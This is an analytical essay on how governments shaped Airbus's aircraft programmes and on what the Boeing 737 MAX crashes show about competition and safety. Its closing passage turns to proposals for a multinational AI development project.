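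An early sale can still have lasting value if it makes the customer more likely to buy again. Jopp and Spoerer found that newer airlines were more likely to buy from Airbus, by about 0.7 percentage points for each year later they were founded. They think this was because older airlines already had fleets from other manufacturers. Airbus came late to most of these older airlines and needed another way to win them over. Irwin and Pavcnik quote the Airbus executive Alan Boyd, who admitted to "pricing for market share" to win first orders.

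## Company histories of Airbus's customers, market share and national work

Sales data can show that Airbus priced low to win its first customers, but not who made that decision or what the governments paying for it thought. The fullest inside account is IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history by Georges Ville. He worked on the A300 as a French government engineer, helped negotiate the 1969 agreement that launched it, and ran Airbus Industrie's finances from 1974 to 1986. The book includes long recollections from Roger Béteille, who led the design. Ville admits to a great passion for Airbus and is hard on the British, so it helps to check his account against other sources.

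### Why the A300 shrank

At a meeting in London in October 1965, eleven European airlines agreed that they needed an aircraft with 200 to 300 seats. Within that range, Lufthansa wanted a smaller one, Air France a larger one, and British European Airways (BEA) something in between. By early 1968 the design had 300 seats and needed a new Rolls-Royce engine, the RB207.

Works in Progress attributes the smaller design that followed to Air France and Lufthansa, and Airbus agrees that the main European airlines were cutting their forecasts of passenger growth. Béteille gave at least as much weight to the engines. In May 1968 Rolls-Royce quoted him about $1.54 million for the two RB207 engines on each A300, and it could raise that price from 1971. Lockheed was paying about $1.64 million for the three RB211 engines on each L-1011, with the price fixed until delivery. Two engines should have cost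 much less than three, but the A300's would have cost only about $100,000 less per aircraft.

Béteille started work on a version that could use existing engines, but kept it quiet because he feared that an open change of plan would give the project's many doubters an excuse to end it. The official teams carried on with the 300-seat aircraft while a small group near Paris redid their work for one about 10% smaller in each dimension. The smaller cabin had about 81% of the floor area and room for roughly 250 seats.

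The French government was one of the doubters. In the summer of 1968 it wanted Henri Ziegler to run Sud Aviation, but it also wanted to drop the Airbus to reduce spending. Ziegler insisted on continuing and got six months. The government also wanted jobs, and Airbus recounts that Ziegler told the transport minister, Jean Chamant, that stopping would put 30,000 people out of work, most of them French.

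The airlines did influence the details of the design. Béteille chose a fuselage wide enough for eight seats in a row and two standard freight containers side by side underneath. It weighed about 400 kg more than one designed around special containers, but Air France's director of operations had confirmed that using standard ones was important. Air France then found 250 seats too few, so Airbus stretched the aircraft to 270 seats, and the airline signed a letter of intent for six aircraft in September 1970. Although state-owned, Air France behaved like any other customer in these discussions.

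### Did Britain leave over the engine?

Britain left Airbus before the consortium chose an American engine over Rolls-Royce's. In December 1968 Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, told Parliament that the consortium planned to use the Rolls-Royce RB211 on the smaller aircraft (Hansard's *European Airbus*). Britain had no guarantee of this when it declined to join the new project in April 1969, and Airbus chose General Electric's engine that October. These dates contradict the common explanation, given by Works in Progress and by Rodriguez (2023) in the American Compass case study *Airbus's Industrial Flight Plan*, that Britain left because of the change of engine.

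Hansard (1969) records that Benn was not satisfied with the market, the economic prospects, or the development costs and how the sponsors would recover them. He also complained of "the lack of a firm commitment to a European engine". He said France and Germany had changed their minds on this and on a second British condition, that airlines should place orders before the launch. In his view, the greatest political disaster would be to abandon economic criteria when investing public money in advanced technology.

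The minister was also responsible for Concorde, but the Concorde treaty left him little room to apply such criteria to it, while the Airbus memorandum of 1967 had committed Britain only to a preliminary design phase.

Poor sales prospects were also a respectable reason for Britain to give in public, and it had other reasons, including the cost of the RB211 and the rival BAC 3-11. Britain twice proposed that the three governments assess the BAC 3-11 and the smaller A300 together. France and Germany declined, according to Hansard (1969).

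Ville remembers that a technical comparison took place anyway, and he regards the British proposal as a delaying tactic. A British assessor named Courtney attached a margin of error to each estimate of the A300B's performance and added the margins together, which made the aircraft seem unable to fly its planned routes. Ville objected that independent errors partly cancel out, so they should be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Nine margins of 1% add up to 9%, but by Ville's method they combine to 3%. According to Ville, Courtney accepted the calculation and the A300B passed.

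This makes the technical objections look weak, but has no bearing on whether airlines would buy the aircraft. Benn's doubts about sales proved reasonable for several years. Britain's own European airline, BEA, was also an unlikely first customer because it had ordered 26 British Tridents in July 1968.

*Perfidious Albion*, an academic article on Britain's withdrawal from Airbus, stresses the country's weak finances and the bill for Concorde, but concludes that Rolls-Royce finally ended British participation. The article states that Rolls-Royce stopped work on the RB211, the engine for the smaller version of the aircraft, but Benn's answer in December 1968 shows that the company had stopped work on the RB207, which only the larger version needed.

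The engine mattered, but Rolls-Royce engines alone probably would not have secured British funding. The BAC 3-11 had Rolls-Royce engines, and the next British government still refused to pay for it in 1970.

### The way back in

After Britain refused to pay for the work, Hawker Siddeley, the British firm designing the A300's wings, stayed on as a subcontractor. It invested £35 million of its own money, and the West German government covered much of the remaining cost. Hawker Siddeley could attend board meetings but not vote.

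This arrangement gave Britain a way to return. In 1978 Airbus needed a new wing for its second aircraft, the A310. While the British hesitated, people in the partnership began to talk about making the wing elsewhere. The British government then lent a reported £50 million, and British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, became a full partner in January 1979.

The government again wanted evidence of sales. Airbus says that one condition of its funding was an order from a British airline, and that Freddie Laker's airline met this condition by ordering ten A300s in late 1978. British Airways, which the state owned until 1987, did not place an Airbus order of its own until 1998.

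### Money without control

France and West Germany launched the A300B on 29 May 1969 with an agreement that kept ministers out of most decisions. According to IRSEM, the industrial partners would define the aircraft, choose suppliers, divide the work and manage the money. The governments kept a say only in the choice of engine and the production contracts.

In return for this limited role, the governments advanced all the development money the partners needed, a fixed sum of 2,050 million francs at 1968 prices, adjusted for inflation. They did not check what the firms actually spent. The repayment terms were unusually gentle. The partners repaid 0.06% of the total advance on each of the first 130 aircraft, 0.17% on each of the next 20 and 0.35% on each of the 210 after that. Over 360 aircraft, these levies would repay 84.7% of the advance, and a charge on spare parts was to cover the rest.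 By the end of 1979, ten years after the launch, Airbus had delivered 81 A300s, so the levies had returned about 5% of the money.

Ville thinks the agreement survived because the negotiators had no time to spoil it. De Gaulle resigned as president in April 1969, and they wanted to sign before the first round of the election to replace him, on 1 June. The real negotiation took three weeks. German auditors would have objected to several clauses, including the fixed payment without cost checks, but had no chance to. In this case, political pressure to hurry led to a contract that gave the engineers more freedom.

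Like the Concorde treaty, the agreement contained no procedure for leaving, so an easier exit can't explain why the A300 fared better.

The two reserved decisions show what might have happened if ministers had controlled more. German officials favoured Rolls-Royce engines and French officials favoured Pratt & Whitney. Airbus recommended General Electric, which had no government behind it and so had to make an attractive offer. The governments compromised by accepting General Electric's engine as standard and Rolls-Royce's as an alternative, which no A300 ever used. The French engine maker Snecma got 22% of the production work on General Electric's engines for the A300. Airbus sent the production contracts, the other reserved decision, to the governments in March 1978 and never got an answer. Ville suspects that ministers feared approval would commit them to more spending.

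### Who wanted market share?

In their declaration of July 1967, the ministers spoke of European cooperation and of economic and technological progress, but named no market share. According to Airbus, the target of at least 30% came from Béteille and Felix Kracht, the production director. They thought that Airbus could reach it only with a family of aircraft for short and long routes.

The governments had an interest in sales volume, since their repayment schedule assumed 360 sales. But the managers, not the governments, were already planning several aircraft.

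Between December 1975 and the spring of 1977, Airbus took a single order, which the customer later cancelled. At the end of 1976 it had 28 aircraft in production, of which only 12 were due to go to customers. The other 16 were "white tails", aircraft with no airline's colours on the fin. Some people wanted to close the production line, but Airbus's managers thought that would put the company out of business, so Airbus slowed the line to one aircraft every two months.

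Eastern Airlines gave Airbus a way into the American market. Eastern wanted to replace its L-1011s, which burned a lot of fuel, but had little money. It asked Airbus to take them in exchange for A300s, and Airbus refused. Béteille then offered Eastern four of the unsold A300s for six months at a very low rent, so that it could try them on its routes. The two companies announced the deal on 2 May 1977. Works in Progress puts the rent at one dollar for the four aircraft and three spare engines, while Ville says only that it was low.

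The loan was a reasonable risk because the aircraft were nearly finished, had no buyers, and would have earned nothing in storage. A successful trial with a big American airline would also be very valuable. Eastern became Airbus's first American buyer in 1978, and by the end of the decade Airbus had 26% of the market by value.

Established private manufacturers also made sacrifices for market share. Boeing had recently cut its price to win an order from Singapore Airlines. When the airline bought A300s two years later, in a better market, it paid about 10% more than Airbus had first asked.

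Airbus's managers made the offer to Eastern, but its partner firms carried the risk. The partners accepted the deal but protested at what they saw as Airbus's irresponsibility. The governments backing them had advanced the development money and were covering some of the losses. They don't appear to have asked Airbus to pursue market share aggressively, but their support allowed its managers to try. Their patience was limited, and in 1977 the German side cut the production rate without the others' agreement.

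Some sales involved governments more directly. South Korea bought French Exocet missiles, and Ville thinks that France made Korean Airlines' 1974 order for the A300, the first from outside Europe, a condition of the sale, though he adds that the aircraft suited the airline well. Spain joined Airbus on the unwritten understanding that Iberia would order the aircraft. Iberia cancelled its order in 1974 and bought from Boeing, which strained relations between the governments until the airline ordered again in 1977. In the United States, by contrast, Airbus kept the French and German embassies out of its sales campaign and told airlines that American firms made about a third of the aircraft by value.

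### A family of aircraft, slowly

The case for a family of aircraft was partly that it would lower costs. Airbus could reuse the A300's fuselage width, and the tools for making it, on the A310, A330 and A340. From the A320 onwards, similar cockpits let pilots move between models after a short course, which gave an airline that had bought one Airbus a reason to buy another.

The A320 was to have fly-by-wire controls, in which computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's commands. Some people at Airbus wanted to build a long-range aircraft first, but Béteille preferred the A320, partly because of demand and partly because he thought mistakes would be cheaper to correct on a small aircraft. Short-haul jets also make many more flights, so the engineers would learn faster. Commercial ambition led to a cautious order of work here, though Béteille also said Airbus had to risk failure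 more than its established rivals did.

The governments delayed the A320. Air France announced in June 1981 that it intended to buy 25, but Airbus did not launch the aircraft until March 1984, while the partners argued over funding and work share during a recession. Ville includes the delay among the harmful effects of German policy. If the sponsors had cared most about beating Boeing to the market, they would presumably have settled these arguments sooner.

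Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after its founding. By then it was no longer satisfied with 30% of the market. It adopted a goal of half, reached it in orders in 1997, and passed Boeing in deliveries in 2003.

### Dividing the work

Béteille divided the A300 among the national firms according to what he thought each did best, and said he did not worry about "the colour of the flag". Kracht's rule was that each task should be done once, at one site. Engineers who had worked on earlier joint projects knew how expensive it was to do everything twice.

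The governments cared more about how the work was divided between countries. An early draft of the 1969 agreement required a geographical balance of work across the airframe and its equipment. Ville persuaded his colleagues to remove most of this requirement because he saw that it could give Sud Aviation a reason to choose American suppliers over French ones. If a French supplier won a contract, Sud Aviation would have to give up some of its own work to keep the national totals balanced. A softer rule remained for production, and Ville spent more than twenty years negotiating over what it meant.

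The partners also disagreed about money. In May 1974 Air France paid 62 million francs for its first A300, before the partners had agreed how to share sales income. Ville sent it all to Aérospatiale, which had spent far more than Deutsche Airbus on equipment. Deutsche Airbus stopped its payments to Airbus Industrie in protest, and Aérospatiale did the same. Ville then announced that he would pass on no more sales income until the partners agreed on rules, and they took more than two years to do so.

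Over time, Airbus duplicated some of the work Kracht had wanted to keep in one place. For years it assembled every aircraft in Toulouse, then flew it to Hamburg to have the cabin fitted. After launching the A321, a longer A320, in 1989, it set up a second assembly line, in Hamburg. Airbus justified the new line by the savings from assembling and fitting out an aircraft at one site. The line also gave Germany final assembly work, which it had lacked.

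Rodriguez reports that by the mid-1990s Airbus's factories built aircraft 12–15% more cheaply than Boeing's. She attributes this to European labour rules that made layoffs hard and so encouraged automation and training. That explanation suits an advocacy group that favours industrial policy, but the cost advantage still counts against the view that national quotas made Airbus inefficient. Work sharing may have raised Airbus's costs while other parts of its system lowered them by more.

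Companies could also use work share to put pressure on governments. Aviation Strategy's *Airbus prepares to bet the company* (2000) reports that BAE Systems (formerly British Aerospace) threatened to build the A380's wings in Italy or Canada. The British government agreed to lend £530 million. Ministers were unenthusiastic about financing a large and profitable company, but they liked the promised jobs at a time when carmakers were cutting theirs. Demand for the aircraft was still uncertain when they committed the money, about nine months before Airbus decided to go ahead. No airline had signed a binding order, and United and British Airways were showing little interest.

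### The A380's wiring

Each A380 contains more than 500 km of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed much of it with an older version of the CATIA design program than engineers in Toulouse used for other parts of the aircraft. The two versions did not exchange data properly, so changes to the structure did not always reach the people designing the cables. When workers in Toulouse tried to wire the fuselage sections from Hamburg, some cables were too short. They had to take out wiring and refit it by hand. Each airline had ordered a different cabin, so a fix for one aircraft might not suit the next.

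Airbus announced delays to the A380 in June 2005, June 2006 and October 2006 that eventually totalled about two years. Singapore Airlines received the first aircraft in October 2007. Airbus attributes the delays to bottlenecks in designing and installing the wiring and to the customised cabins. This is accurate, but it leaves out the software and the national sites that had chosen it.

The governments' responsibility is mostly indirect. The two sites had belonged to separate national firms until 2001, and each had its own tools and managers. Work sharing had kept them apart for thirty years. But no minister had asked for two versions of a design program, and stronger management could have put both sites on the same version without moving any jobs.

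The dispute over what to do next was openly political. Christian Streiff became head of Airbus in July 2006, proposed simplifying how it divided work, and resigned about three months later after failing to get the authority he wanted from EADS, the parent company. AviationPros' *Airbus Learning the Hard Way about the Strings Attached to Government Money*, an opinion piece from that time, says that politicians in every country complained and that Streiff quickly lost his job.

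His successor, Louis Gallois, announced a restructuring plan called Power8 in February 2007, after a dispute over how to divide work on the A350 had delayed it. The plan cut 10,000 jobs over four years and spread the cuts across France, Germany, Britain and Spain. Airbus tried to sell several factories but kept most of them.

AviationPros contrasted this mess with Boeing's 787, which it presented as the product of market discipline, but the 787 later entered service more than three years late, in 2011. Boeing had no sponsor governments telling it how to divide the work, and it had outsourced much of the design and production to suppliers around the world. By the end of 2020, according to Rodriguez, it still had about $20 billion of the programme's costs to recover. Large projects spread over many sites can go wrong with or without government sponsors, although politicians made it harder for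 Airbus to reorganise afterwards.

The politicians were defending factories, and their objections to restructuring did nothing to get the A380 into service sooner.

### From veto to minority stake

The mergers of 2000 and 2001 were supposed to give Airbus one management and one set of accounts. EADS owned 80% of the new company and BAE owned 20%. A board with five members from EADS and two from BAE decided on new aircraft and large investments.

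EADS was carefully balanced between countries. A French holding company, which the state shared with the Lagardère group, owned about 30%, and the German carmaker DaimlerChrysler held an equal share. The Spanish state held about 5.5%. EADS had a French and a German chairman, and a French and a German chief executive. A pact gave the main shareholders control over board appointments and important decisions. BAE sold its 20% of Airbus in October 2006, during the A380 crisis, which left Britain with Airbus factories and loans to the company but no shares in it.

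The double leadership lasted until July 2007, when French President Nicolas Sarkozy and German Chancellor Angela Merkel went to Toulouse to announce a single chairman, a German, and a single chief executive, a Frenchman. Merkel helped choose the management even though the German government did not own shares directly.

In September 2012 EADS and BAE proposed a merger in which EADS's shareholders would own 60% of the combined company. Britain wanted limits on French and German state ownership, partly to protect BAE's defence work in the United States. Germany wanted equality with France and was worried about jobs and the location of the headquarters. The companies abandoned the plan on 10 October, saying they could not reconcile the governments' interests. Governments with small stakes or none had stopped a deal that both managements wanted. Many accounts blame Berlin above all, though BAE's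 largest private shareholder also had serious doubts.

That failure led the main shareholders to agree in December 2012 to end their pact, and EADS's other shareholders approved the change in March 2013. France and Germany could each hold up to 12% of the company and Spain about 4%. The states gave up their power to appoint directors and veto ordinary business decisions, but kept special protections for sensitive defence work. As part of the deal, Germany's state bank bought shares from Daimler, which increased the German state's stake just as the shareholder states lost much of their formal control.

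The three states now own about 26% of Airbus between them, with France and Germany at just under 11% each. In 2025 Airbus paid a dividend of €3 a share for the previous year, including a special payment of €1. Airbus has roughly 790 million shares, so the three governments together received about €600 million. They are also still lenders to the A350 programme, so they have an interest in both profits and deliveries.

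Political demands continue, but more of them now concern defence. In 2025 Airbus, which represents Germany in a joint European fighter project, was in a bitter dispute with France's Dassault over leadership and work share. The arguments were much like those over the A300, but only governments buy fighters, so no airline can settle the dispute by refusing to buy the plane.

### Restraint or patience?

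Works in Progress argues that Airbus succeeded because strong managers put customers first and were willing to upset governments. The smaller A300, the American engine and English as the working language support this. Rodriguez credits government backing and guidance, and points to Airbus's twenty years without an operating profit. The slow levy and the white tails of 1976 also support that account.

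The two explanations are more compatible than they sound. Under the 1969 agreement, governments supplied the money and mostly did not interfere with the product. They might well have insisted on an engine that suited a national firm if they had controlled the design, and there would have been no A320 if they had demanded a return within ten years. But "guidance" seems too generous a description of the governments' role, because they nearly cancelled the project in 1968 and delayed its best-selling aircraft in the early 1980s.

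Airbus was also lucky in its rivals. Boeing had spent more than $2 billion on developing the 747, and Ville believes this left it without the money to develop a competitor to the A300 in time. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas were losing money too. The rise in oil prices after 1973 hurt demand for all airliners, but it favoured twin-engine airliners such as the A300 over those with three engines.

Airbus shows that a company sponsored by several governments can make a product that customers prefer. But this one case can't show which of Airbus's features were necessary, because they all occurred together and people study Airbus largely because it succeeded.

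Failures from the same period are somewhat useful comparisons with Airbus. Concorde had patient governments but almost no customers. The Mercure, a French short-haul jet launched in 1969, is a better test because a private company, Dassault, chose the design. The state advanced 360 million of the 750 million francs it cost. Dassault had impressive market studies and reasoned that 90% of airline routes were under 1,000 km, so it designed the Mercure for those routes. But as Béteille pointed out, almost every airline also has some longer routes and wants aircraft that can fly both. Dassault sold ten, all to the French domestic airline Air Inter, and the sales repaid none of the state's advance.

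## Accident inquiries on rivalry and safety

Accident investigators can demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them, so their inquiries provide the most direct evidence of whether competition made Airbus or Boeing cut corners. The main case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in response to a new Airbus. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of the decisions behind the aircraft. Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Its tone is often prosecutorial, but it quotes Boeing's documents at length.

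### How Boeing came to build the MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of the A320 with new engines and up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been considering an all-new replacement for the 737 since 2005. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees he didn't expect to put new engines on the existing 737, and that customers saw little sense in the idea.

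American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. That spring its head reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him of a large Airbus order. On 20 July 2011 American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 with new engines. Boeing formally announced the re-engined 737 on 30 August, with commitments for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that developing it would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

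Competition therefore changed, within months, which aircraft Boeing built. The pressure reached Boeing through a customer. As far as this evidence shows, no government had asked Airbus to hurry, but Airbus, which governments had supported for forty years, could still push its private rival to compete on speed.

Airbus had re-engined the A320 first, so re-engining was not reckless in itself. But Airbus had an easier job because the A320 was about twenty years newer than the 737 and stood higher off the ground, which left more room for large engines. Boeing had to mount the MAX's engines further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled.

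### How MCAS worked and failed

In certain manoeuvres, the new engines made the MAX's nose rise too readily. If the nose rises too far, the wings can lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The MAX had two sensors, one on each side, that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots pulled it back up, MCAS could push it down again.

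On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings after landing but didn't mention the switches. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

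### Schedule, training and disclosure

The House committee found that managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics. The next year managers turned down an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and because it might have forced pilots to train in a simulator.

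Avoiding simulator training was a design objective of the programme. Easy conversion for pilots was a selling point for Boeing, as it was for Airbus, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing almost $400 million if Southwest had used all its options.

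This goal affected what Boeing disclosed. In June 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed had not heard about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval and the request.

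In November 2012 a test pilot in Boeing's simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or the airlines.

A cockpit alert was meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert, without telling the FAA or its customers.

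These decisions were also terrible for Boeing's business. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion, almost fifty times the largest possible bill under the Southwest clause. A company that understood the danger and cared only about profit would have accepted simulator training, but the people in charge apparently did not understand the danger. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS depended on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone badly.

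### Was competition to blame?

Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have designed a new aircraft instead of the MAX. But the MAX did not require a dangerous version of MCAS. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, which it could have done from the start. Competition therefore explains the choice of aircraft and some of the pressure on costs better than it explains the fatal flaw in MCAS.

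Many former employees blame a change of management. Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later became chief executive, said he wanted Boeing "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". His successor, James McNerney, who led Boeing when it chose the MAX, objected to ambitious new designs. Works in Progress quotes him saying "the more-for-less world will not let you pursue moonshots".

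The 787 gives this explanation some support. It was an all-new aircraft, yet regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Investigators found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and weak FAA oversight, much as the House committee later did with the MAX. The problems therefore went beyond one hurried response to the A320neo. But the 787 also competed with Airbus, so its case doesn't rule out competition as a cause.

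Financial targets are another possible cause. According to the economist William Lazonick, whom the committee cites, Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. The total is about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Boeing could clearly have afforded more testing, although if it had kept the money it might have spent it on something else. A new design would also have taken longer, and by 2011 Boeing was worried about losing customers in the meantime.

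A third explanation is delegation. The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. At least four of them knew about the simulator test, and the committee found no sign that any told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure. But European regulators also rely on manufacturers' engineers for much of this work, so delegation alone can't explain why Boeing and Airbus fared differently.

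In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the crew lost control. Crews had reported problems with the sensors before, but the French investigators did not attribute the crash to rivalry with Boeing.

State ownership can't be credited with the difference between the A320neo and the MAX, because Airbus was also ahead, had a newer aircraft to modify and had private shareholders of its own. With only two manufacturers to compare, no one can separate the effects of Airbus's lead and newer aircraft from the influence of governments. The comparison does suggest that the manufacturer that is behind has more reason to hurry.

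### Accident rates and profits

Flying became safer as competition between Airbus and Boeing intensified, which suggests that their rivalry did not usually make aircraft less safe. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimated that one passenger died for every 1.3 million boardings worldwide between 1988 and 1997, the year the Boeing merger left two large manufacturers. From 2018 to 2022 the figure was one in 13.7 million, even though that period includes both MAX crashes.

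The death rate is a rough check on whether competition made aircraft less safe, because better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance all lowered it, and many passengers were flying on aircraft designed decades earlier. Competition could have made new designs slightly less safe while everything else improved, but any such effect was too small to reverse the trend.

Studies of airlines provide some evidence that financial pressure can be dangerous. In a 1990 paper, the economist Nancy Rose compared 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that the less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines. This fits the idea that companies short of money spend less on safety, but Boeing was not short of money when it developed the MAX. The test would be hard to repeat for manufacturers, because there are few of them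 and design faults rarely cause crashes.

### Approval before release

A public authority must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft may carry passengers. Most countries require no such approval for frontier AI systems. The manufacturer submits analyses and test results, and the regulator can demand more tests or changes. When a manufacturer modifies an older aircraft, the regulator amends the existing certificate and can exempt the new version from some newer rules. For example, the FAA let Boeing leave out a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings because Boeing argued that installing one on the 737 MAX would be impractical and expensive.

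Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. By then it had more than 3,600 orders, but it could not deliver any of the aircraft without that approval. Certification therefore delayed release, but it failed to catch the worst problem. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, and even then it concluded in a draft report that the MAX complied with the rules.

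The FAA also had reason to ground the MAX sooner. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

The FAA has been much stricter since. Boeing had planned to put the smallest version, the MAX 7, into service as early as 2019, according to Bernama (2026). The FAA approved it on 3 August 2026, after what the FAA (2026) called "almost a decade of extensive review". ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reports that the FAA required new flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and an engine anti-ice system redesigned so that it would not overheat.

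The FAA did not certify the largest version, the MAX 10, until 20 October. Haynes (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, reports nearly 1,000 test flights and 1,555 orders. The MAX 10 is Boeing's main competitor to the A321neo, so the delay hurt Boeing commercially.

Regulators caused only part of this delay, since Boeing also faced technical problems and a pandemic. Politics sometimes helped Boeing. In 2020 Congress set a deadline after which new aircraft would need a modern alerting system. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were about to miss it, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. Even so, the FAA made Boeing wait for years while its only large rival kept selling aircraft.

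### Factory faults and official findings since 2024

A factory can build an approved design incorrectly. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Four bolts were missing. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also criticises the FAA for not making Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" faults in how it handled the removal of parts.

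An earlier audit reached a similar view of the regulator. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) called those processes ineffective and made 16 recommendations. Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024) reported that, five years after the MAX crashes, the FAA had still not shown how it would resolve allegations of undue pressure on Boeing staff who worked on the agency's behalf.

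The inspector general has since found problems in the FAA's handling of a safety device in the MAX's engines. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the FAA board with the final say did not address all the concerns of the agency's accident investigators.

Meanwhile, the FAA has been returning certification work to Boeing. Each new aircraft needs its own certificate before delivery, and the FAA took over issuing these for the MAX in 2019. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some aircraft (FAA, 2025). The FAA let Boeing resume issuing them from 20 July 2026, saying that FAA inspectors could then spend more time looking for risks earlier in production (FAA, 2026). This may be a better use of inspectors, but it again depends on Boeing's employees being willing to report problems.

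### Why disasters are a biased sample

Inquiries into disasters can't show how often engineers resist commercial pressure, because nobody investigates an aircraft that flies safely. Suppose twenty programmes are all under severe schedule pressure, and engineers resist it in nineteen. Investigators would examine only the twentieth, so they would find pressure in every case they studied. Many successful programmes may have had countdown clocks too.

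Hindsight also makes warnings stand out. In 2015 one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. That question now looks decisive, but Boeing's engineers must have raised many others that their colleagues answered correctly.

Boeing's 2016 survey avoids part of this problem because it predates both crashes. Of those who replied, 39% reported undue pressure and 61% did not. The survey did not record how often people gave in to the pressure. Without similar surveys from Airbus, or from Boeing before the A320neo, the result also can't show how much of the pressure came from competition.

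## What proposals for a joint AI project would let governments demand

No group of governments has yet built a frontier model together, so AI has no equivalent of Concorde's cabinet papers or Airbus's loan contracts. Most proposals for a joint project come from researchers who can't commit any government, but we can still treat them as draft founding documents and ask who pays, who owns the project, who votes on releasing a model, where the revenue goes and how a member leaves.

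### Catching up, or replacing the race

Some proposals are meant to help countries other than the United States and China catch up with the leading developers. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan have each spent heavily on AI and got little for it. National labs train models that hardly anyone uses, and private firms are too small to compete. Even in France, its home country, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market. The paper proposes a "Public AI Company" that would combine existing labs and sell access to one set of models. National bodies would run the models and adapt them to local languages.

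*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and the EU's at 5%. It raises a similar worry, that countries without a frontier model must either depend on foreign ones, which the owner can restrict, or use less AI and fall behind. Its 29 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, want these countries to pool their computing power, researchers and data.

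Leicht (2026) wrote *The Moonshot* days after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, which cut off American allies as a side effect. Leicht argues that if frontier AI brings a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States can withdraw it at will, other countries need a frontier model of their own. But he says he doubts they will build one. He still prefers deals for access to American models, and accepts that some readers will take his cost estimates as proof that the plan is hopeless.

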